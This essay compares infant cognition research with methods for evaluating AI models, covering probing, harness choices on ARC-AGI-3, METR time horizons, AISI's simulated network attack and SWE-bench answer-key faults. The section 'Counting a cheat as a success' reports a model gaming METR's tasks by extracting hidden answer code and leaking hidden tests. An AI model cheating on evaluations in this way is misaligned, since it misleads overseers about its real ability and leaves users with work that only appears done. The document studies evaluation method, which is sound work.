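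The controls also made the tasks harder for the models. A child could adjust her direction continuously, whereas a model wrote a command such as "turn 180 degrees" and received one picture after the turn. The agent could therefore turn past a reward off to one side without the model receiving a picture of it. Mecattaf and colleagues report that agents often lined up almost correctly with a reward and then just missed it. Each model also had only 12 attempts at the permanence level, three at each of four tasks, so one lucky success would raise its score by about 8 percentage points. Matched tasks with visible rewards, like those in O-PIAAGETS, would have made these failures easier to interpret.

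### A-not-B without an object

*In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (2024) turns the A-not-B task into a text-only test. It treats the infant error as a failure of inhibition and tests whether a language model can break a pattern established by its prompt. For example, a prompt might contain several sample questions whose correct answer is always option A, followed by a new question whose correct answer is B. A model that answers A makes an error similar to that of an infant who keeps reaching for the first hiding place.

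Like the infant version without a toy, this test has no hidden object, so it can't show whether a model understands that objects persist. A model that continues the pattern may be failing to inhibit a response, but people also put examples in a prompt to show a model what they want, so the model may be treating the pattern as an instruction. Topál and colleagues explained the infant error in much the same way.

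### What each format can show

| Format | What a pass shows | What could fake it | What could mask the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at paired films | The model's predictions depend on an object it can no longer see | An accidental difference between the films, or settings chosen to fit the answers | A window too short to include the object, or large errors about irrelevant details |
| Questions about films | The model can use the object's movements to choose an answer | A familiar scene, a clue in the wording, or a memorised item | Losing track of the cups, too few frames, or an awkward answer format |
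| Search in an arena | The agent acts on the location of an object it can't see | A rule of going to the last visible location | Poor steering, coarse controls, or a limit on the number of moves |
| A-not-B in text | The model can depart from a pattern in its prompt | Ignoring the examples altogether | Taking the pattern as an instruction |

Passing tests in the first three formats, with suitable controls, would be much stronger evidence of object permanence than V-JEPA's surprise scores alone. But many systems can take only one of the tests. V-JEPA, as Garrido and colleagues tested it, can't answer questions or move an agent, and Gemini's text answers don't provide a measure of surprise at each frame. Psychologists can at least compare looking and reaching in the same infant.

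### Where the comparison with infants fails

V-JEPA's surprise score exists only because researchers calculate it, whereas infants look at things whether or not anyone is timing them. To calculate the score, researchers have to choose how many frames the model sees, how fast the video runs, and whether to use the average or the highest error. Garrido and colleagues chose the number of frames that gave the best result for each physical principle, but researchers can't adjust an infant's attention span in the same way.

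The researchers wanted to know whether the model had the necessary information at all, so it was reasonable to look for the best settings. Evaluators call this elicitation. When a researcher picks the best of many settings, the score may be partly due to luck. Luck doesn't explain the main result here, because V-JEPA's scores fell only slightly when the researchers used the same number of frames throughout, and it also did well on IntPhys films whose answers were not public.

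Training data is a bigger problem for language models. Unlike an infant, a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen descriptions of Piaget's experiments, and perhaps the test items themselves. Li and colleagues took some of their pictures and videos from the internet and public datasets, so some models may have already seen them. Researchers can limit the problem by keeping tests secret, as Bordes and colleagues did with the answers to their held-out set. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced the arena's first test battery, whose tasks were kept hidden during a competition for the same reason. It also asked later users to disclose how they had trained their agents, because an agent can learn to solve the particular tests rather than to find food in general.

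Nearly every infant who fails to lift the cloth will have object permanence within two years, so a psychologist who concludes that she lacks it is at most wrong about when the infant acquires it. A trained model may never acquire the capacity if its developers leave it unchanged, and no later success will show whether the evaluator was right.

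## What language models say, do and represent

Researchers with access to a language model's internal workings can test it for the same capacity in several ways. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly choosing one of the likelier tokens. Researchers can ask it a question and read the answer. They can also compare the probabilities it assigns to a right and a wrong continuation without asking anything, or examine its activations, the numbers it calculates on the way to a prediction. These measures often disagree, and grammar is the easiest case to follow.

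### Preferring the right sentence but giving the wrong answer

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" as an example. A researcher finds the probability of each sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If a model gave "has" a probability of 5% after "Every child" and "have" 0.1%, and "studied" were equally likely after either verb, the grammatical sentence would be 50 times as probable as the other.

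Now the researcher shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks which is better English. The model has to predict a digit at the end of a long prompt, which is a different task from predicting a verb after "Every child", so the two predictions may not agree. If the model gives "2" a probability of 60% whichever sentence comes second, it will be right in one order and wrong in the other, and will score 50% overall, the same as guessing.

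The scoring also matters when the researcher asks about one sentence at a time. Suppose the model gives "yes, this is a good sentence" a probability of 80% for the grammatical sentence and 65% for the ungrammatical one. Its answer to both is yes, so it again gets 50% if we score its answers. Comparing the two probabilities instead shows that the model can tell the sentences apart.

Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The tasks included predicting the last word of a sentence, deciding whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and judging grammar. With a few exceptions, the probabilities the models assigned were right at least as often as the answers they gave when questioned. The less a question resembled next-word prediction, the more weakly the answers correlated with the probabilities. Hu and Levy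 conclude that a model's wrong answers about grammar are not conclusive evidence that it has failed to learn the rule.

*Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that models asked to judge whether a sentence is grammatical typically begin by paraphrasing or translating it, and often lose the feature that matters for the judgment. A model that restates "Every child have studied" as "All the children have studied" has corrected the agreement error it was supposed to find.

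Hu and Levy suggest that if language models have a competence distinct from their performance, it lies in the probabilities they assign to sentences, while their answers to prompts are performance. Millière and Rathkopf also count the direct question as an auxiliary demand. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that models have no such distinction. In his view, people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but a model's errors directly reflect its competence. Hu and Levy reply that models also correct errors when they receive examples or write out their reasoning first.

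That is right if the capacity is following grammatical rules, since people follow rules they can't describe. It would be wrong for a model that has to mark students' essays, because explicit judgment is the capacity that matters there.

Sentence probabilities are also not always available. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped providing some of the probabilities they had used from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Outside researchers may have only a closed model's answers to work with, even when there is a good case for another measure.

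### The dispute over 80 sentences

Two groups reached opposite conclusions from the same sentences because they used different measures. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3, davinci2 and davinci3, and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half were correct. They asked about each sentence ten times, because someone who knows a rule should give the same answer every time.

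The models were right 57% of the time and answered yes 75% of the time. Davinci3 answered yes 89% of the time and was right 56% of the time. These figures imply that it answered yes to about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers also changed from one repetition to the next. Dentella and colleagues argue that models should be more consistent than people, who get tired and distracted, and that these results cast doubt on claims that models have a human-like command of language.

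In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied by writing, for each sentence, a counterpart that differed only in the relevant point of grammar. The models davinci2 and davinci3 gave the grammatical version the higher probability nearly every time, except in sentences with one clause nested inside another. People also did badly on those, at 47%. The higher the probability a model gave a sentence relative to its counterpart, the more often people accepted it.

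Hu and colleagues also noticed that Dentella and colleagues had told people to press one of two keys but had let the models answer freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. Some of the answers counted as human errors may have been correct. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical.

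Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, object to using one standard for people and another for models. People judged single sentences, whereas the probability test only measured which of two sentences was more likely. Leivada et al. looked for a cut-off that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences by probability alone. The best cut-off sorted only 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, which is about as accurate as the models' original answers.

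But a single cut-off is a poor test, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and words. If every word has a probability of 10%, a five-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a ten-word sentence 1 in 10 billion. The cut-off would therefore reject many long, correct sentences and accept short, incorrect ones, even for a model that never made a grammatical mistake. Comparing matched pairs of sentences controls for this, just as V-JEPA's surprise was informative only when researchers compared two versions of the same scene.

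The critics reply that people don't need a pair to judge a sentence. This is a real difference between people and the models, but it concerns the ability to classify single sentences rather than sensitivity to the rule. The critics also suggest that models may prefer grammatical sentences only because these are more common in their training data. The exact sentences in such tests are often too unusual to have been common anywhere, so the preference has to come from something more general. It could still be something simpler than a rule, such as the fact that "child has" is more common than "child have".

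*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reviews the dispute and says the negative results "should be strongly qualified". That seems fair, because the models in the original study were sensitive to most of the rules but bad at answering questions about them. The better scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are harder to interpret, because the 80 sentences were already online when Hu and colleagues tested those models. All of these models are now years out of date, so the dispute is more useful as a lesson in method than as a guide to what current models can do.

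### Why smaller models lose more

A question's auxiliary demands should lower scores most for the models least able to meet them. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took this prediction from research on children. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared the models' answers to direct questions with the probabilities the models assigned to text. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared answers the models wrote with the models' choices among supplied answers.

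The easier method generally gave higher scores, and the gap was smaller in larger models. A gap in percentages can shrink just because large models are close to 100%, so Hu and Frank measured it in log odds, which spread out scores near 0% and 100%. For example, a small model that scored 80% by one method and 50% by the other would have a gap of 1.39 in log odds. A large model that scored 95% and 90% would have a gap of 0.75, which is still smaller.

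This pattern was statistically significant in three of the four areas, although the evidence for grammar was weak (p = .046). It didn't appear in every family of models, and on grammar the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance on the direct questions at every size tested. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, on two of the tasks throughout its training, and the easier method revealed each ability earlier. A researcher asking when the model "acquired" an ability would get a different answer from each method, as psychologists do with infants.

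Reflective reasoning was the exception, and it shows how an easier test can give a model too much credit. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. A model passed the easier version if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models did so by a slight margin, but they gave some other wrong answer a higher probability than either. They therefore passed Hu and Frank's comparison, though they would rarely have written "$1.50" themselves.

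An easier test therefore does not necessarily isolate a capacity better. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to "has" and "have" removes the need to interpret a question. Having the model choose between two prices also prevents other mistakes, but avoiding those mistakes is part of solving the problem.

### False belief without a question

Researchers have also used probabilities to test language models for false belief. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) describes tests of 41 models with publicly available parameters. Each passage is similar to the story of Maxi's chocolate. An object moves from a start location to an end location, and a character either knows about the move or doesn't. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the two locations as the place the character would look.

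They used the logarithm of the ratio of the start location's probability to the end location's. Suppose a model gives the start location 4% and the end location 8% when the character has missed the move, and 1% and 10% when she hasn't. The results are log(4/8) = −0.69 and log(1/10) = −2.30. The model gives the end location, which is the true one, the higher probability both times, so it gets the false-belief passage wrong. But it favours that location much less when the character has a false belief, so the character's knowledge affects its prediction.

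The models were sensitive to what the character knew, but less so than people. Even after the researchers controlled for the models' probabilities, what the character knew still helped to predict where people said she would look. So the patterns these models learned from ordinary text can account for some of the human effect, but not all of it.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) follows a similar ability through training. Every model did best on true beliefs, where the character knew as much as the reader. The largest Pythia model came close to Olmo2 13B, a larger and newer model, on true beliefs but not on false ones. As with children, success on true beliefs is weak evidence of the ability.

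A cue to what the character knew also had opposite effects on false-belief and true-belief passages. We would expect this if the cue pushed the model towards one location whatever the character believed, since a push towards the start location raises the score for false beliefs and lowers it for true ones. If the model tracked the belief itself, the cue should improve its score in both cases.

### Stating a fact and using it

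In grammar, models can follow a rule and still answer questions about it badly. With other people's knowledge, the gap can run the other way. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote two-sentence stories with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions:

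- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

There are 1,147 stories, and three people checked each one. The table gives the scores of some of the 21 models tested. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
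| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Most models answered that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but they often predicted that she would report it and usually said it was unreasonable for her to pay. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that offering to help would put the neighbour in danger and predicted that the neighbour would keep away. It didn't consider whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

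Gu and colleagues then put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt for the later questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67% to 97% on behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judgment. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B improved slightly more on behaviour, to 83% and 90%, but still scored only 42% and 26% on judgment. General advice to consider everyone's mental state made little difference. So these models could usually infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary doesn't know", but they often didn't work out what Mary knew unless prompted.

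The gap may be smaller than it appears in the table. The character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answered "no" to the awareness question would score 100%. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the study, scored 92% on awareness but 22% on behaviour, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62% on awareness. The smaller model's higher awareness score is more plausibly due to a bias towards "no" than to a better understanding of people.

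The judgment question has the same flaw, since the correct answer is always that the action is reasonable. Scores of 10% or 15% are far below chance, so those models consistently gave the other answer. They may have taken "reasonable" to mean wise given all the facts, including the mould. To rule out both problems, Gu and colleagues could add matching stories in which the chips are in a clear bag and Mary can see the mould.

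A bias towards one answer doesn't easily explain the behaviour scores, because the two actions the model chooses between are different in every story. Those scores and the effect of the reminder are the best evidence that models can state a fact about what someone knows and then fail to use it. The newest model in the study, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so the gap may be smaller in current models. But the gap didn't shrink steadily as models improved, since GPT-5 did worse on behaviour than the older o1-preview.

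This is the reverse of the order in infancy research, where infants pass looking tests before searching tests and, if the early gaze results hold up, before they answer correctly about Maxi. The difference probably arises because the question "Is Mary aware of the mould?" indicates that Mary's awareness matters, while a model asked "What will Mary do next?" has to infer this from a story whose most striking fact is the mould.

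### What a probe can read

So far, each measure has used the model's output. A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from the activations instead. To build one, researchers do the following:

1. They run the model on many texts for which they know the answer to some question, such as whether a particular square on a game board is occupied.
2. They record the activations for each text.
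3. They train the probe to predict the answer from the activations.
4. They test the probe on texts it hasn't seen.

A typical probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model has three activations, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.4, and the probe uses the weights 2, 1 and −1, then subtracts 0.5 from the total. The score is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is positive, so the probe classifies the square as occupied.

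If the probe is accurate on new texts, the activations contain information about the square. But the model may never use that information. A network's activations retain many details of its input that have no effect on what it does next, just as a tree's rings record its age but don't determine when it grows. A powerful enough probe may also compute the answer itself from a record of the moves. Researchers can check for this by applying the same kind of probe to an untrained network, a control that Garrido and colleagues used for video models.

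A probe can also miss information that is there. Suppose a square is occupied when exactly one of two activations is high, and empty when both are high or both are low. A probe that uses a weighted sum of the activations can't separate the two cases, even though the model's later steps could use the information. Researchers who rely only on probes can make both false attributions and false denials.

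### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change the activations and see what happens to the output. In the example above, lowering the first activation from 0.9 to 0.2 changes the probe's score from 0.7 to −0.7, which means "empty". If the model uses this information, it should now predict moves that suit a board where the square is empty. If its predictions stay the same, it may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere. If it starts to produce nonsense, the change may only have damaged the model.

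The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. Kenneth Li and his colleagues (2023) trained a model on game records that list the moves but don't show the board. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, recounts how they found information about the state of the board in the model's activations. When they changed this information, the model's predictions about the next move changed too. This also worked for boards that can't occur in ordinary play, so memorised games can't easily explain the result.

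It is much stronger evidence than an accurate probe alone. Wu accepts that the model has learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves.

What researchers can conclude from changing a model's activations depends on how they change them and on what else they know. Wu describes another language model in which a pattern of activations responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Amplifying this pattern changed the model's output. But a pattern amplified beyond its normal strength may have effects that it doesn't have in normal use, so the responses to text and pictures are also important evidence.

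In a simpler case, Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a small network on addition with numbers that start again from zero after 112, the way a clock starts again after 12. The network saw only 30% of the possible sums in training. They worked out the method it used and tested their account by disabling parts of the network. Knowing the method gives them good reason to expect correct answers to sums that nobody has tried.

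### Using a map and making one

The AI researcher Andrew Ng took the Othello result as evidence that language models "build world models" and, to some extent, understand the world. Wu thinks the evidence supports his claim if it means that the trained model represents a board and uses the representation. It doesn't follow that the model could learn the rules of another game from examples.

To explain the difference, Wu imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. They answer every question about the map identically. Each then receives a report on a new six-place network, covering all 15 possible connections. One system draws a new map, but the other keeps using the old one. No question about the old map, however difficult, could have revealed this difference.

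Wu also distinguishes learning a stated rule from finding a rule in examples. A system might apply any rule it reads and still be unable to work one out from labelled examples. Anyone who reports that a model "learned the concept" should therefore say whether it was given the rule or had to discover it. If the model worked with a search program that generated and checked possible rules, the model and the program discovered the rule together.

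Psychologists rarely need to be so careful, because an infant who knows that a toy still exists under a cloth either worked this out herself or was born knowing it, and she will go on learning. Developers usually stop training a model before they release it. Once training stops, the process that produced Othello-GPT's representation of the board is no longer running, so the model's success at Othello is little evidence of what it could learn next.

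### Matching the measure to the claim

When the measures disagree, the choice between them depends on what we want to know about the model.

| Claim | Suitable measure | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions are sensitive to a rule | Probabilities of matched continuations | A simpler cue, such as a common pair of words |
| It will answer users' questions correctly | Direct questions in several wordings, with different right answers | A bias towards one answer |
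| It will use a fact without a reminder | A task that depends on the fact but doesn't mention it | An ambiguous task |
| Its activations contain some information | A probe tested on new cases | A probe that works out the answer itself |
| It uses that information | A change to the activations with a predicted effect | Damage to the model, or a second copy of the information |
| It can find a new rule for itself | New examples without the rule | Examples it has already seen in training |

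A model's probabilities are partly comparable to implicit competence, and its answers to explicit competence. Models pass grammar tests that require no report earlier than tests that require one, as infants do with other capacities, and the gap narrows as models get larger and infants develop.

But in infants the labels separate spontaneous responses from deliberate ones, and a language model's probabilities and answers are not divided in that way. When a model answers "1" to a question about grammar, it is predicting the next token by the same process it uses to choose between "has" and "have". Models that write out their reasoning before answering come closer to deliberation, but they still failed many of the behaviour questions in SimpleToM.

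The labels "implicit" and "explicit" don't fit the SimpleToM gap either. Gu and colleagues describe predicting Mary's behaviour as an implicit use of knowledge about her mind, but the model answers a question both when it predicts her behaviour and when it says whether she is aware of the mould. If both tasks are explicit, the labels can't explain why one is harder.

A single scale of strength also doesn't explain the results, though it might for infants. If direct answers always needed a stronger representation than other uses of the same knowledge, models should not be able to say what Mary knows before they can use it. A theorist could set different thresholds for grammar and for other minds, but would need a reason other than the scores. Without such a reason, it is more informative to report that a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, or answered the question wrongly,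 than to say that its knowledge is implicit.

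## Benchmark scoring rules and the verdicts they produce

Tests of grammar and false belief usually need only a short answer. Testers also give AI systems longer tasks, such as learning an unfamiliar game, repairing a program or breaking into a simulated network. These tasks require more decisions from the tester, including what the system may remember, what counts as success and how often it has to succeed. Each decision can change the verdict on the same system.

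### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. A system's score depends on whether it completes the levels and how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

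The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that controls what a model sees, retains and can do during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the visible notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

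| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. Higher spending doesn't explain the gap either, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

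OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the case for the adapter using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that these settings match how it trains its models and how customers use them. They also make the comparison with people fairer, because people remember what they were thinking on their last move.

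ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every developer's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed under those conditions. But Harding and Sharadin noted that identical conditions can limit one system more than another. When the harness discards a model's earlier reasoning, it hinders a model that has learned to rely on that reasoning more than other models.

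The adapter is the fairer test of what Astra can do in ordinary use. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, although the ranking partly reflects how well each model takes notes. Many reports, including TNW's, made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

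ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public ones. Both can be right, because many individuals may fail a game that others can solve, and extra actions lower the score. ARC Prize sets its baseline for each level at the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it excludes those who gave up. Astra's 62.7% is therefore well below a perfect score but may be above the average person's, although the 48% estimate is for a different set of games.

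OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize as saying that Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity". That figure comes from the adapter, which the quotation doesn't mention.

### Time horizons and reliability

A score on a set of games doesn't tell us how much useful work a system can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) therefore proposed the time horizon, which expresses a system's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a research non-profit, calculates it:

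1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, most of which involve software. METR averages their successful times to get each task's length, or relies on estimates where it has no reliable times.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

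If t is how long a task takes a person and h is the AI system's 50% horizon, the system's chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t equals h. The horizon is therefore a length of human working time, not how long the AI system works on the task.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures determine the rest of the curve. The odds of success are 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%, so making a task about 10.7 times shorter multiplies the odds by four. This gives a β of about 0.58. A 95% success rate means odds of 19 to 1, which the curve reaches at a task length of about 1.9 minutes, or 289 minutes divided by 154.

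| Required success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 52 hours | Extrapolation from the curve |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 95% | About 2 minutes | Extrapolation from the curve |

A 50% success rate might be enough for someone who wants a draft to check, but someone who wants to leave the model unsupervised needs a much higher rate. By that standard, the same model can handle only very short tasks.

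The 95% figure illustrates how the curve works, but it is not a measurement. In a post on the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that even the 80% horizon is not independent of the 50% horizon, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and its top and bottom can't be fitted separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten, which lowers the model's 80% horizon even though it hasn't become worse at anything. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length. Almost all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible, every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

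The curve can also fit the results badly. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, and those failures pulled the curve down. Only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect.

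A 50% success rate can average over tasks that a model always completes and tasks that it always fails. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, Opus 4.5's rose only from 289 to 320, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. These changes mostly lie within the original margins of error, which for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours, but they give reason to doubt small differences between models.

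METR's human times come from contractors who are new to each task, and an engineer who knows the code might finish sooner. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks, METR had only estimates of how long a person would take. The kind of work makes an even larger difference, since METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. A time horizon is therefore of little use unless its domain is given.

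### Counting a cheat as a success

The curve can be drawn only after someone has marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Marking the attempts was the hardest part when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

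| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can change the verdict. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those four tasks out. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, within it under the second and exactly on it under the third.

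METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits a customer who needs the work done as requested, since a program that passes the tests without doing the work is useless to her. But the rule can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task legitimately. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with programming it didn't do. Finding a way to cheat was still difficult, and an evaluator worried about hacking would want to record it as a separate ability.

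Leaving out the cheating attempts resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of discarding outputs that are not directed at the task. Here it removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is over a year of continuous work. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun those tasks. METR thinks the prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

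METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Under its usual rule, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes. If cheats count as successes, Sol is far ahead of both. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

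### Partial credit

When a task has many steps, a tester can record how far a system got as well as whether it finished. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results for two Anthropic models.

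| Model | Attempts that completed all 32 steps | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 (69%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 (50%) |

Only Mythos Preview can carry out the attack if the test requires completing every step, but when scored by average steps completed, it is better than Opus 4.6 without being a different kind of system. The average also doesn't show how uneven Mythos Preview's attempts were. Its three complete runs account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not many more than Opus 4.6 managed.

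Full completion is the better measure of whether a model can take over this network alone. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning of that ability, because Opus 4.6 averaged half the steps before any model had finished them all. A half-finished attack may also be useful to a criminal who can do the rest. But the steps are not equally hard, and a model can complete many easy ones before reaching an obstacle it would never overcome. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones. If a tester gives each milestone equal credit, steps in smaller milestones count for more, because 32 steps can't be divided equally into nine groups.

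Failure can also have more than one cause. Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second simulated network, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. AISI says this doesn't necessarily show that the model is weak at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first. Getting through those systems is an auxiliary demand if the test is meant to measure skill at attacking industrial equipment, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model could attack the whole site.

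### Answer keys that reject correct answers

A tester can choose a sensible rule for success and still apply it with a faulty answer key. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems:

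- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded particular details of the repair. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions. A correct repair that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for something the description didn't request. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two others.
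- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to problems OpenAI picked because they were difficult for o3, not to the whole benchmark. But 82 problems are still 16% of the full 500. A programmer who failed these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the models' remaining failures could therefore have come from the tests rather than a lack of ability.

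GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the description didn't clearly request, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their official repairs from memory. Under the same tests, a model could therefore be credited with an ability because it remembered the expected repair, even if a model that wrote a different correct repair was judged to lack it.

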